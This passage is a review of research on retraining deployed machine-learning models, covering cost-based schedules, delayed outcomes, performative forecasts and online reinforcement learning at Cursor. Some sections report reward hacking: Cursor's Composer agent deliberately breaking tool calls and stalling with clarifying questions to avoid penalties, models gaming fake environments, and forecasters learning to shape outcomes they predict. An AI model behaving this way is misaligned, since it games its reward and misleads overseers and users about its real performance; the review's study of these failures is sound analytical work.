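*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents CARA, an algorithm that weighs the cost of retraining against the errors caused by keeping a stale model. CARA measures staleness only on the kinds of queries the model receives. For example, if an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions, a change in the price of studio flats isn't a reason to retrain. The developer states the cost of retraining as a number of wrong answers. CARA then uses past data to tune one of three rules, which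 trigger retraining when staleness passes a threshold, when accumulated staleness passes a threshold, or at a fixed interval.

The table compares the first rule with two drift detectors on real data. The cost figures show how much more each method cost, in per cent, than the best schedule chosen in hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Data | CARA threshold | ADWIN | DDM | Never retrain | Accuracy, CARA and ADWIN |
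|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8 | 286 | 157 | 17 | 0.68 and 0.72 |
| Flight delays | 6 | 86 | 100 | 141 | 0.60 and 0.62 |
| Forest cover | 26 | 74 | 57 | 189 | 0.66 and 0.80 |

CARA had a much lower cost, partly because the detectors kept retraining at the same rate even as the cost of retraining rose. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis also claim better accuracy than the detectors, but their own averages don't support that. On the electricity price data, never retraining cost far less than following either detector.

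In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) forecast the costs instead. They fit a simple regression to a handful of earlier versions to predict how often each present or future version will be wrong in each later period. They retrain if that lowers the predicted total cost, using a cautious estimate (the 95th percentile) to allow for prediction error. Their method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, although they claim all seven in the abstract. CARA did slightly better on flight delays, and some of the other margins were tiny.

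On electricity price data, when retraining was cheap, the method retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy. The best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. So even the better methods can retrain too rarely and lose accuracy when retraining is cheap.

They also prove that over T periods, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, which gives a quick check on whether to retrain at all. Here α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the most that one more period of training data can change the error rate. With T = 10, L = 0.01 and α = 0.9, the limit is 0.5, so the developer shouldn't retrain. With α = 0.09, the limit is 7, while the square-root rule suggests retraining about every four periods, or twice in total. The limit is therefore better for ruling out retraining than for choosing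 an interval.

Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, continually updates an undeployed copy of the model. "Learning debt" is how far the copy's estimates have moved from the deployed model's, adjusted for the deployed model's age. In simulations, retraining when this debt passed a tuned threshold cost about a third less than retraining on a tuned fixed schedule, and it cost less in all 72 settings with drift. The fixed schedule may have been a weak baseline, because in runs without drift it still retrained 47 times in 200 periods and cost three times as much as never retraining.

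The debt threshold's cost was only 2.5% lower than that of CUSUM, a standard method that adds up the gap between the two models' scores and retrains when the total passes a limit. Katz also tried a rule that retrains when the expected loss from waiting one more period exceeds the cost of retraining, c. It lost to CUSUM in 66 of the 72 settings. Under the square-root rule, comparing c with one period's loss makes the developer wait too long, which may explain the result. The regression that predicted the loss may also have been poor.

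### When retraining less often costs little

In some fields, models go stale so slowly that the retraining interval hardly matters. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested intervals from one week to one year on ten models that each learn from thousands of product sales histories at once. The data were daily sales for about 28,000 product-store pairs at Walmart and weekly sales for about 15,000 online products.

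In one study of sales forecasting, most models that predicted a single number lost less than 5% of their accuracy even when they were never retrained during the test year. On the weekly data, moderately less frequent retraining improved accuracy. Forecasts of the range of likely sales lost more accuracy, up to 5–6% on the daily data. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. The study estimated that a retailer of Walmart's size could cut its annual computing bill for daily forecasts from about $750,000 to $250,000 by going from weekly retraining to none.

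These results apply to stable demand, which Zanotti assumes. Many of the models also received recent sales as inputs, so they had current information even when their weights were old. The estimate also leaves out the cost of worse forecasts. At that scale, a 5% larger error could easily cost more in unsold food and empty shelves than the $500,000 saved.

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its drift-triggered policy had an average AUC of 0.641, against 0.661 for retraining every year, at a stated cost of 12 units instead of 45. The 12 is inconsistent with the paper's own count of one retraining at 5 units and two recalibrations at 1 unit each, which add up to 7.

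Frequent retraining can also make forecasts jump between model versions. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) studies this instability separately from accuracy. A shop that has to change its orders after every jump should count those changes as part of c.

### Moving the weights forward without new data

If a model's weights change steadily from one version to the next, a developer might continue the trend instead of waiting for new outcomes. The simplest method is

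next weights = current weights + k × (current weights − previous weights)

where k sets how far to go. In the shop example, repeating the first step from 30% to 51% would give 72%, far past the 56% at which retraining settles.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this method and several others on news text, scientific papers, satellite images and a century of school yearbook photos. They used no data from after the training date, even to choose k. No method consistently beat using the latest version of the model. Averaging several past versions usually reduced performance because the older ones brought in outdated patterns. When they used future data to find the best k, it was often below one and sometimes negative. A negative k moves the weights back towards the previous version.

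Shrinking all the weights slightly helped a little with language tasks but not with the others. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* had reported more success with extrapolation, but Madaan and colleagues point out that its method used text from the future period and tuned its settings on future examples, neither of which a developer forecasting next month would have.

### Outcomes that arrive late

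The square-root rule assumes that a new model is up to date on the day it goes into use. If outcomes take D days to arrive, the newest case it can learn from is already D days old. The average daily cost becomes

c/T + aT/2 + aD

The last term doesn't depend on T, so the best interval stays the same, but the total cost can be much higher. The loans in the backtest example have a three-month wait, so D is 90. With a = $200 and c = $10,000, the delay costs $18,000 a day and the other terms add $2,000. Even if retraining were free and continuous, the $18,000 would remain. This developer would probably gain more from current inputs or an earlier sign of the outcome than from retraining more often. Time spent training and testing the new version also adds to D.

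Training on whichever outcomes have arrived can make a predictor worse. If the shop service forecasts shortages within four weeks, the developer can record a shortage the day it happens but has to wait the full four weeks to confirm that there wasn't one. Recent cases with known outcomes will therefore include too many shortages. The developer should leave out every case whose four weeks haven't ended.

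In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli V and Ji (2026) tested the effect of receiving outcomes late, delaying them by up to 2,000 flights in a stream of 120,000. Their model's F1 score, which combines how many late flights it catches with how many of its warnings are right, didn't fall. But the score was at most 0.22, and calling every flight late would score about 0.30, so the model had learned too little for the test to show whether late outcomes matter.

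### Short intervals and the predictor's own effects

The rule also ignores people's reactions to the forecasts, which reach the next version more often when the interval is shorter.

The table uses the version of the shop example in which outside conditions stay the same and publishing a forecast p adds 0.7 × p to a shortage rate of 30%. It gives the forecast a year after the service first publishes 30%.

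| Interval | Training data | Forecast after one year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Latest year | 51% |
| Three months | Latest three months | 83% |
| One month | Latest month | 99% |
| One month | Latest twelve months | 59% |

A developer who responded to rising errors by switching from yearly to monthly retraining would speed up the runaway. A long training window slows it because most of the training cases predate the recent forecasts, but adapts poorly to outside drift. The retraining interval matters much less if people react weakly to forecasts. For example, with the earlier figures of 45% and 0.2 × p, yearly retraining gives 51% after a year and monthly retraining on the latest month gives 56%.

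Training only on cases whose forecasts were withheld removes the feedback loop however often the model is retrained, but it leaves less data. Suppose the shop service withholds one forecast in ten, so it has 5 usable late deliveries a week instead of 50. If the rate without forecasts rises from 30% to 45% over the year, the best window is about 114 cases, or 23 weeks of data. The typical error rises from 2.6 points to 5.7, nearly as much as the 6 points that stockpiling adds to the record when the service publishes 30%.

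## What training on fresh outcomes gains and how it rewards influence

Training on recent outcomes can improve a forecaster in two ways. The model can learn what has changed in the world, or it can get better at forecasting in general, for example by learning to search before it answers. Only the first is a reason to keep training after deployment, but most published experiments measure the two together.

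### FutureWorld

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, describe a system that trains language models every day on how their own forecasts turned out. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers, gets a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that earned more. The system works like this:

1. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes/no questions, about 2,000 a day. A language model filters out questions that are unimportant, unsafe or impossible to settle from public evidence, and the system keeps 500, spread across subjects.
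2. At 20:00, the model in training researches each question with a search tool and gives a probability. It does this four times per question, and the system stores every attempt, including the searches.
3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened and adds the outcomes to the stored attempts.
4. Each attempt earns a reward of −(p − outcome)², which is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better.
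5. The system updates the model's weights.

The update uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares attempts at the same question. Suppose the four attempts give the event probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, with an average of −0.30. The last two are above the average, so the update makes attempts like them more likely. The reward covers the whole attempt, so it also trains the model's choice of searches.

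On average, 36% of the questions had no published outcome when the system looked for one, so it discarded them. At that rate, eight days of training used about 2,600 questions and 10,000 scored forecasts, which is very little for language-model training.

The researchers trained three small open models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, for eight days. They then tested all nine daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. They measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. The paper plots these gains without stating their size. In a separate five-day test with other kinds of question, all three models improved with training, and on some days they beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4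 with web search. That test has at most 50 questions a day, so results for single days are noisy.

The experiment shows that training on outcomes works, but it doesn't show that the outcomes have to be fresh. Testing this would have required training a copy of each model for the same number of steps on older questions. The models improved in most subjects, which suggests that they learned general skills. If so, a developer could stop training on day eight and keep most of the benefit for some time.

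The models may also have learned to look up betting odds. Han, Zhang and colleagues didn't block access to prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices act as forecasts, and they leave the effect of that access for future work.

### Which of FutureWorld's questions a forecast could affect

Most of the example questions in the paper are about outcomes that a forecast can't change. These include whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F, who will win a Japanese football match, and whether Donald Trump will visit North Korea by the end of the month.

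Two examples are different because a forecast could affect the outcome. One is to predict the price of a type of pig in China on a given day. If farmers trusted a forecast of falling prices, they might sell early and push the price down. The other is to predict which words Google will say on its next earnings call, from a list that includes "Banana", "Dividend" and "TikTok". The speakers can read forecasts and choose their words in response.

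Even these questions were probably safe in the experiment, because the system stores the forecasts for scoring and no step in the loop shows them to farmers or Google executives. FutureWorld therefore effectively trained its models on withheld forecasts. A company could run the same code on forecasts that its customers read, and then the outcomes would include the customers' reactions.

### Training on replayed events

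A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by replaying events that have already finished. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,568 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 18.8 million dated news articles. The model forecasts each question as of three to ten past dates, and can search only articles published by each date. The system already has the outcome, so it can score each forecast immediately. It uses 1,338 earlier questions for training and 230 later ones for testing.

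When a model forecasts an event that is already over, its forecast can't change the outcome, so the model can't improve its score by influencing events. But other people's forecasts, including the Polymarket prices at the time, may have influenced the outcome.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used these events to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model released in July 2025. The events all happened after its release, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. The training events ended in February 2026, and the test questions ran from March to May. Here the Brier score adds up the errors over all possible answers.

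| Version | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier score, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, FutureX | Brier score, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |

The trained model was better on events up to three months after its training data ended, with no further training. This is fairly good evidence that much of the benefit of training on outcomes comes from a lasting skill. Neither paper compares replayed and live training on the same model, so it's unclear how much fresh outcomes add.

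The researchers also measured separately how much the model gained from using articles better and from finding better ones. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one's Brier score was about 0.06 better. Four models, including these two, scored only 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles the trained model had found than with those the untrained model had found. Most of the gain therefore came from skill at turning evidence into probabilities, which probably goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of the news.

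They also found a flaw in standard GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the spread of the group's rewards, and this division changes which forecast the training favours. By their formula, if an event has a 45% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 45%, training pulls them towards about 40%, then towards 35%, and they keep moving towards zero. In their experiments, training with the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed which answer the model considered most likely. They recommend leaving the division out.

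Replay protects fully only if the events took place before the service began publishing. After that, the service's forecasts may have affected the newest events available for replay. If the shop service replays last year's late deliveries, it learns the 51% figure, which includes stockpiling. Replay can't reward a forecast for causing a shortage, because the record is fixed, but the service still learns the effects of earlier forecasts.

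### Four forecasts for the shops

In the shop example, publishing a forecast p makes the shortage rate r = 0.45 + 0.2p. The expected Brier score, (p − r)² + r(1 − r), simplifies to p² − 2pr + r. The table compares four forecasts the service might publish.

| Forecast | How the service arrives at it | Shortage rate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Frozen before conditions changed | 51% | 0.2940 |
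| 45% | Trained on withheld forecasts | 54% | 0.2565 |
| 56.25% | Retrained repeatedly on published forecasts | 56.3% | 0.2461 |
| 58.33% | Chosen for the best score after its own effect | 56.7% | 0.2458 |

Full retraining improves the score by 0.0479. Training on withheld forecasts achieves about 78% of that improvement (0.0375) without using any outcome that the service affected.

Each improvement in the score comes with more shortages. Raising the forecast from 45% to 56.25% makes it exactly right and causes about two more shortages per hundred warnings.

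The last row uses the forecast's own effect to improve the score. With r replaced by 0.45 + 0.2p, the expected score becomes 0.6p² − 0.7p + 0.45, which is lowest at p = 0.7 ÷ 1.2, or 58.33%. This forecast is wrong by 1.7 points, but it makes shortages slightly more common. Since they already follow more than half of all warnings, that makes them easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast "performatively optimal" and prove that it generally differs from the stable point, using a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. The stable point for the coin is μ/(1 − ε) above 50% and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε) above 50%, where ε is the strength of the effect and μ is how far the coin leans towards heads when the forecast is 50%. Setting μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2 gives the 56.25% and 58.33% in the shop example.

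Exploiting the effect improves the score by only 0.0003 here. By the method used earlier to compare published versions, a developer would need about 1.2 million cases per version to detect the difference. The gain grows quickly as forecasts cause more stockpiling. The next table keeps the underlying rate at 45% and varies how much stockpiling each point of forecast causes.

| Points of shortage per point of forecast | Stable point | Best-scoring forecast | Brier scores of the two | Cases needed per version | Share of the gain from withheld forecasts |
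|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56.25% | 58.3% | 0.2461 and 0.2458 | About 1.2 million | 78% |
| 0.3 | 64.3% | 75% | 0.2296 and 0.2250 | About 27,000 | 59% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% | 0.1875 and 0.1500 | About 970 | 40% |

The best-scoring policy in the last row is to announce every shortage as certain, which makes 85% of them happen. A learner that tries both forecasts could discover this from fewer than 2,000 cases. Withheld forecasts also recover much less of the score here, so developers will be most tempted to stop withholding forecasts in the services where withholding them matters most.

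### Which training methods seek influence

Suppose the service raises its forecast slightly. Its expected score changes at the rate

2(p − r) + 0.2(1 − 2p)

The first part is the ordinary effect of moving the forecast towards or away from the outcome rate, and the second is the effect of making shortages more or less predictable. At the stable point of 56.25%, the first part is zero and the second is −0.025, so a slightly higher forecast would score better.

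Ordinary training uses only the first part, because it treats the recorded outcome as fixed. Programmers can enforce this with a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the training software ignore how one quantity depends on another. When the outcome comes from the real world, the software ignores the dependence anyway, because it has no formula for how shoppers react.

Perdomo and colleagues analyse two procedures of this kind. One refits the model completely on each new round of data, and the other makes a single small update per round, as online training does. Both reach a stable point if the score is suitably curved and people's reactions aren't too strong. If any of these conditions fails, refitting may never settle. Under similar conditions, the stable point is also close to the best-scoring one.

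Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a forecaster that deliberately maximises its score. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, rewards honesty when forecasts can't affect events. When they can, a forecast is self-consistent if it matches the probability of the event after the forecast has had its effect. They prove that for every proper scoring rule there are situations where the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best score, even when the world dampens the forecast's effect. If this effect is drawn at random from a broad range of smooth possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

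For a yes/no question scored with the Brier score, if the forecast's effect is steady, the error equals the strength of the effect times the forecast's distance from 50%. With a strength of 0.3, the best-scoring forecast is 75%, so the error is 0.3 × 25, or 7.5 points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, errors above 5–10% were common. If a question has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a developer can design a score whose best forecast is as close to self-consistent as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, such as in an election with three candidates.

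They also show that repeated retraining, small gradient updates and prediction markets end at or near self-consistent forecasts. Such forecasts can still do harm. In their version of the earlier failing-bank case, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would come true. With repeated retraining, a forecast that starts just below 60% falls to 10%, and one that starts just above 60% rises to 90%. Influence is not a goal of the training, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank probably survives.

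Other methods deliberately use the model's influence to lower its error. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can have far higher error than the best possible model, and develop algorithms that minimise error after the model has had its effect. A company that only wants the lowest error might reasonably choose such a method. A public forecaster that did so would be optimising its forecast's effect on readers without regard to whether they benefit.

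Reinforcement learning on live outcomes can reward a predictor for influencing them, depending on whether the attempts share an outcome. In FutureWorld's loop, the system scores all four attempts at a question against one outcome. Suppose a service publishes one of them, and this makes the event easier to predict. The attempts then score better on average, but GRPO subtracts the group average, so the shared improvement mostly cancels out. In the shop example, this training would settle near the stable point. If the service instead published each attempt in a different town and scored it on that town's shortages, only the attempt that caused an improvement would benefit from it. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and neither paper tests it.

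| Training method in the shop example | Where the forecast ends up |
|---|---|
| Any ordinary training on withheld forecasts | 45% |
| Repeated refitting on published forecasts | 56.25% |
| Small online updates on published forecasts | 56.25% |
| Reinforcement learning with a shared outcome | About 56.25% |
| Reinforcement learning with a separate outcome for each attempt | 58.3% |
| Keeping whichever version has the best live score | 58.3% |

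The last two methods need enough cases to pick up the difference.

One proposed improvement to training could reward influence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues let their model carry notes from one forecast date to the next, but the notes didn't improve its scores. They suspect this was because training rewards each date separately, and they suggest giving early steps credit for later forecasts. This is harmless with replayed events, but with live events it would reward an early forecast for making the outcome easier to predict by the last date.

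### Adding a penalty to retraining

Hardt shows that a developer can keep ordinary retraining under control even when people react strongly to forecasts. The method adds a penalty of δ × p² to the score during training, which pulls every forecast towards zero. If the outcome rate is a + βp, where a is the part that the forecast doesn't affect, then retraining settles at

p = a ÷ (1 + δ − β)

whenever β is smaller than 1 + δ. In the runaway shop example, a is 0.30 and β is 0.7, so retraining without a penalty climbs to 100%. With δ = 0.7 it settles at 30%, the rate that would hold if nobody saw a forecast. In the main example, δ = 0.2 gives 45%. A penalty equal to the strength of people's reactions therefore gives the same forecast as training on withheld cases, and the service doesn't have to withhold anything.

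The developer has to know that strength. Hardt suggests a penalty of twice the strength to guarantee that retraining settles, but in the runaway example this gives a forecast of about 18%, which is too low. This error matters less for a video site that only needs to rank videos, and Hardt's main result concerns recovering the right direction, not the right size. The formula also uses a single penalty for all products. If shoppers stockpile rice much more than shampoo, that penalty would be too weak for rice and too strong for shampoo.

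### When an outer loop finds the incentive

Krueger and colleagues tested whether a learner meant to ignore its effect on the future does so. In their prediction test, described earlier, learners given ordinary training did not use a trick that made later numbers easier to predict, while learners trained with an outer loop often did. A second test has the same structure but uses actions instead of forecasts. An agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. The researchers train the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating is like publishing a slightly worse forecast today to make tomorrow's events easier to predict.

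Agents with ordinary training defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, the same outer loop as in the prediction test. It replaces the worst 20% of agents with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to their learning rates. Many agents now learned to cooperate. The problem was worse with larger groups and more frequent replacement, because a larger group is more likely to contain an agent that happens to cooperate, and frequent replacement gives the loop more chances to copy it.

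Agents cooperated even when the outer loop replaced them after every round, so the loop did not need to judge them over many rounds to produce cooperation. The researchers think this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so the score the loop compares includes the reward for that earlier choice. To check this, they tried an outer loop that adds up rewards but doesn't copy agents. It led to cooperation only when it looked at more than one round.

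Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even with no outer loop. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited the current move with the previous move's benefit.

A forecasting service could make the same mistake by assuming that scoring each forecast only on its own week's outcomes is short-sighted enough to be safe. Suppose the service publishes similar forecasts every week, and each week's forecasts make the next week's shortages easier to predict. A version that has published influential forecasts for a month will then score well this week because of the earlier ones, and a system that compares versions will tend to favour it.

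The researchers' remedy, context swapping, shuffles learners between copies of the environment. It failed in the simulated news recommender, but in both small tests it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level, except in a group of ten agents with replacement after every round. Those agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping also wouldn't help with stockpiling, because it removes only a learner's reward for making later cases easier. In the shop example, a warning affects the shortage it forecasts, so the version that issued it benefits before it can move to another town.

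These tests date from 2020 and use tiny learners in environments designed to contain the trick. Nobody appears to have repeated them on a language model that learns from its own published forecasts. The simplest modern version would train two copies of a model on the same questions, publish only one copy's forecasts, and compare both copies on new questions with all forecasts withheld. If the published copy scores better live but worse when forecasts are withheld, it has probably learned to influence events. The experiment would also need a check for the GRPO flaw, which pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100% even when nobody reads them.

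### Learning from withheld forecasts

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) calls a predictor trained on withheld forecasts a baseline predictor. It doesn't have the lowest error after publication, but it stays the same under retraining, provided that each round estimates what outcomes would be without deployment. In the shop example, it learns 45% every time, however many people stockpile.

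But shortages follow 54% of the warnings published at 45%, so the service's public record is off by nine points. The service could describe the number as the chance of a shortage if nobody buys extra, or it could add the forecast's effect back in afterwards. A developer who has measured that each point of forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of a shortage can calculate 0.45 ÷ 0.8 and publish 56.25%. That recovers the remaining 22% of the gain without rewarding any version for its influence, though it also causes the extra stockpiling.

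*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests a third option, which is to forecast the outcome given a measurable variable through which the forecast has all of its effect. For shops this could be sales in the days after the warning. The service would give one chance of a shortage if sales stay normal and another if they double, and both could be correct whatever it publishes. But the paper proves that ordinary proper scores generally fail to reward correct forecasts of this kind. A likely reason is that the forecaster can still affect which condition comes true, and can score better by making the one that is easier to forecast more common. The paper proposes a different score, based on how far the forecast is from the distribution of outcomes it produces.

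The cases where the service withholds forecasts also need to resemble the cases it will face. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study predictors that learn from one group, such as an app's current users, and then serve a wider one. In the worst case, the current users do what the app predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the training data make the model look right even though it is wrong about everyone else. They also prove a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it. If the shop service withholds forecasts only in towns where few people use it, it may learn little about shortages in the towns where people rely on it most.

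## Where deployed systems have moved to online training and what holds others back

Some companies train deployed models on users' responses within minutes or hours of receiving them. ByteDance's recommendation models, covered earlier, learn from new clicks about every minute, and drift is a good reason to do so because new videos arrive constantly. The other well-documented cases are a code editor and a ride-hailing service, which train online mostly for reasons other than drift.

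### Code completion at Cursor

Cursor's code editor has a model called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next and shows the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain et al., 2025), the model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept.

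They illustrate the reward with a simple version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when its estimate of p is lower. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

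Cursor updates its Tab model often because the training method needs examples produced by the current version. After each update, Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect fresh responses. In September 2025, each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor didn't choose that interval by measuring how fast the model goes out of date.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them 28% more often. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly the same number of suggestions as before and rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 25% (an invented figure), then for every 100 suggestions the old model showed, rejections fell from 75 to about 54. Jain and colleagues compare the new model only with the old one, not with a copy trained on the same responses in one batch, so we can't tell how much the short cycle adds.

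Tab is also a predictor that earns its reward by influencing people. If a programmer would have written a loop one way but accepts a suggestion that does it another way, the suggestion still earns the full 0.75, even though it was wrong about what the programmer was going to do. This is mostly fine in a code editor, because people want good suggestions more than accurate guesses about themselves. But a public forecaster trained the same way would be rewarded when readers went along with its forecasts. Cursor could measure Tab's accuracy as a predictor by hiding some suggestions and comparing them with what the programmer typed.

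### Cursor's agent and the rewards it exploited

Composer is Cursor's agent model, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and turn users' reactions into rewards.
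2. Calculate a change to all the weights from those rewards.
3. Run the changed model through a set of tests, to catch anything that got worse.
4. Release it if the results are good.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The third step preserves a short gap between learning and release.

Cursor uses live data because users are hard to simulate. Coding models usually train in artificial environments, and a computer is much easier to imitate than the person giving instructions. Models may also behave differently in the two settings. Federico Cassano, research lead on a later version of Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model sometimes detects a fake environment and tries tricks there to raise its reward.

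Live testing showed modest gains for Composer 1.5. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Cursor also reports two ways in which Composer exploited its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits it made, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

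Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users complain, so each attempt works as a bug report. They also say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. In both cases, however, the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor found the second problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, which a company could easily have left unmonitored.

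In both exploits, Composer avoided being scored on cases where it was likely to do badly, without changing events. A forecaster that can decline hard questions without a penalty could learn to do the same.

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and on 30 November the product became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Both accounts of Cursor's training predate the sale, so the practice may have changed.

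### The case for never stopping

The fullest argument for training deployed models continually comes from Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They write about systems that choose actions, not about forecasters, but much of the reasoning carries over. It goes like this:

1. Most real environments are too complicated for a model to learn completely before release, given limited size, data and computing power.
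2. No version that the developer can reach is therefore the best possible one for every situation.
3. Many deployed systems keep receiving a reward signal, such as clicks, completed rides or accepted suggestions.
4. A system in that position does best if it never stops learning from the signal.

They add that the environment keeps changing after release because the system's own actions change it, outside conditions change, people change what they want from the system, and situations come up that training never covered. If a developer freezes a model and retrains it occasionally, its performance will repeatedly drop and recover. A continual learner would avoid these drops.

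Behdin and colleagues accept that some systems don't need continual learning. For example, a program that has solved checkers can't improve by playing more. They recommend continual learning if the system still gets a reward signal, if it gets worse without intervention, and if periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient.

Their main example besides Cursor is Lyft, which matches drivers to passengers. In 2021 it introduced a system that updates its estimates from the results of its own matches. Sending a driver across town changes which drivers are available for the next passenger, so the system changes its own environment. Before the full release, Lyft tested it with switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new systems and compare the results. The new system let drivers complete millions more rides a year and added over $30 million in annual revenue. Even so, Lyft's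 researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

The paper's argument that continual learning can beat a frozen model is convincing, but it doesn't show by how much. A developer who retrains every week may lose very little between updates, as the retailers in the sales-forecasting study did. The paper's experiment uses a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, which gives little evidence of the size of the loss elsewhere.

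The bigger gap in Behdin and colleagues' argument concerns the reward. They limit their case to systems with a trustworthy signal, and give click-through and acceptance rates as examples. They also mention a recommender that changes its users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting the same kind of content, and treat this as a reason to keep learning. But that change can raise the click-through rate without serving users any better, and a continual learner would be rewarded for it. The paper leaves the general problem of predictions that influence their targets to a footnote, which says it deserves further study.

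### What the large language-model developers do

The large developers still appear to release fixed models. The evidence comes mostly from outside the companies, since none of them seems to have published a clear account of how it updates its models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI may collect user feedback, train a new version on it, then test and release that version, but a model doesn't learn while people are using it. The post also notes that outsiders know little about how often the companies update their models. Developers state a training cutoff for each model, which fits this account.

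Releases have become more frequent, which can look like continual learning. One reason, according to the Interconnects newsletter article *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, is that as the reinforcement-learning stage of training gets longer, a developer can copy the model partway through, give the copy safety training and release it while the main run continues. These updates don't have to include data from after the previous release, so they may do little about drift. The article expects this pattern to be normal for several years and argues that a model that actually learns from use would need an unpredictable scientific breakthrough.

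On 27 October 2026 Google Research published a method in which a model alternates between use and "sleep". During sleep, the model moves what it has recently learned into new parameters, then trains on examples it generates. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports that models using the method forgot almost nothing of earlier languages when learning new ones, whereas models trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot the earlier ones. The method is still research, and Google hasn't announced that any product uses it.

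Smaller companies now offer retraining as a service. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-person start-up that raised $45 million. Its customers take an open model, connect it to their own software and retrain it on feedback about its work. Two customers use the service to teach models to analyse contracts and value companies. The founders compare a general model to a clever graduate in a first job, so the retraining is meant to give it experience more than up-to-date knowledge.

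A product described as using "continual learning" may not update its model's weights, so a developer buying one should ask what changes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines the term for language-model agents as updating the model's weights, the stored information around it, or both. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that keep their weights frozen and learn from feedback by building up a store of experience. It reports that one model can use a store built by another.

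### Research systems that learn after deployment

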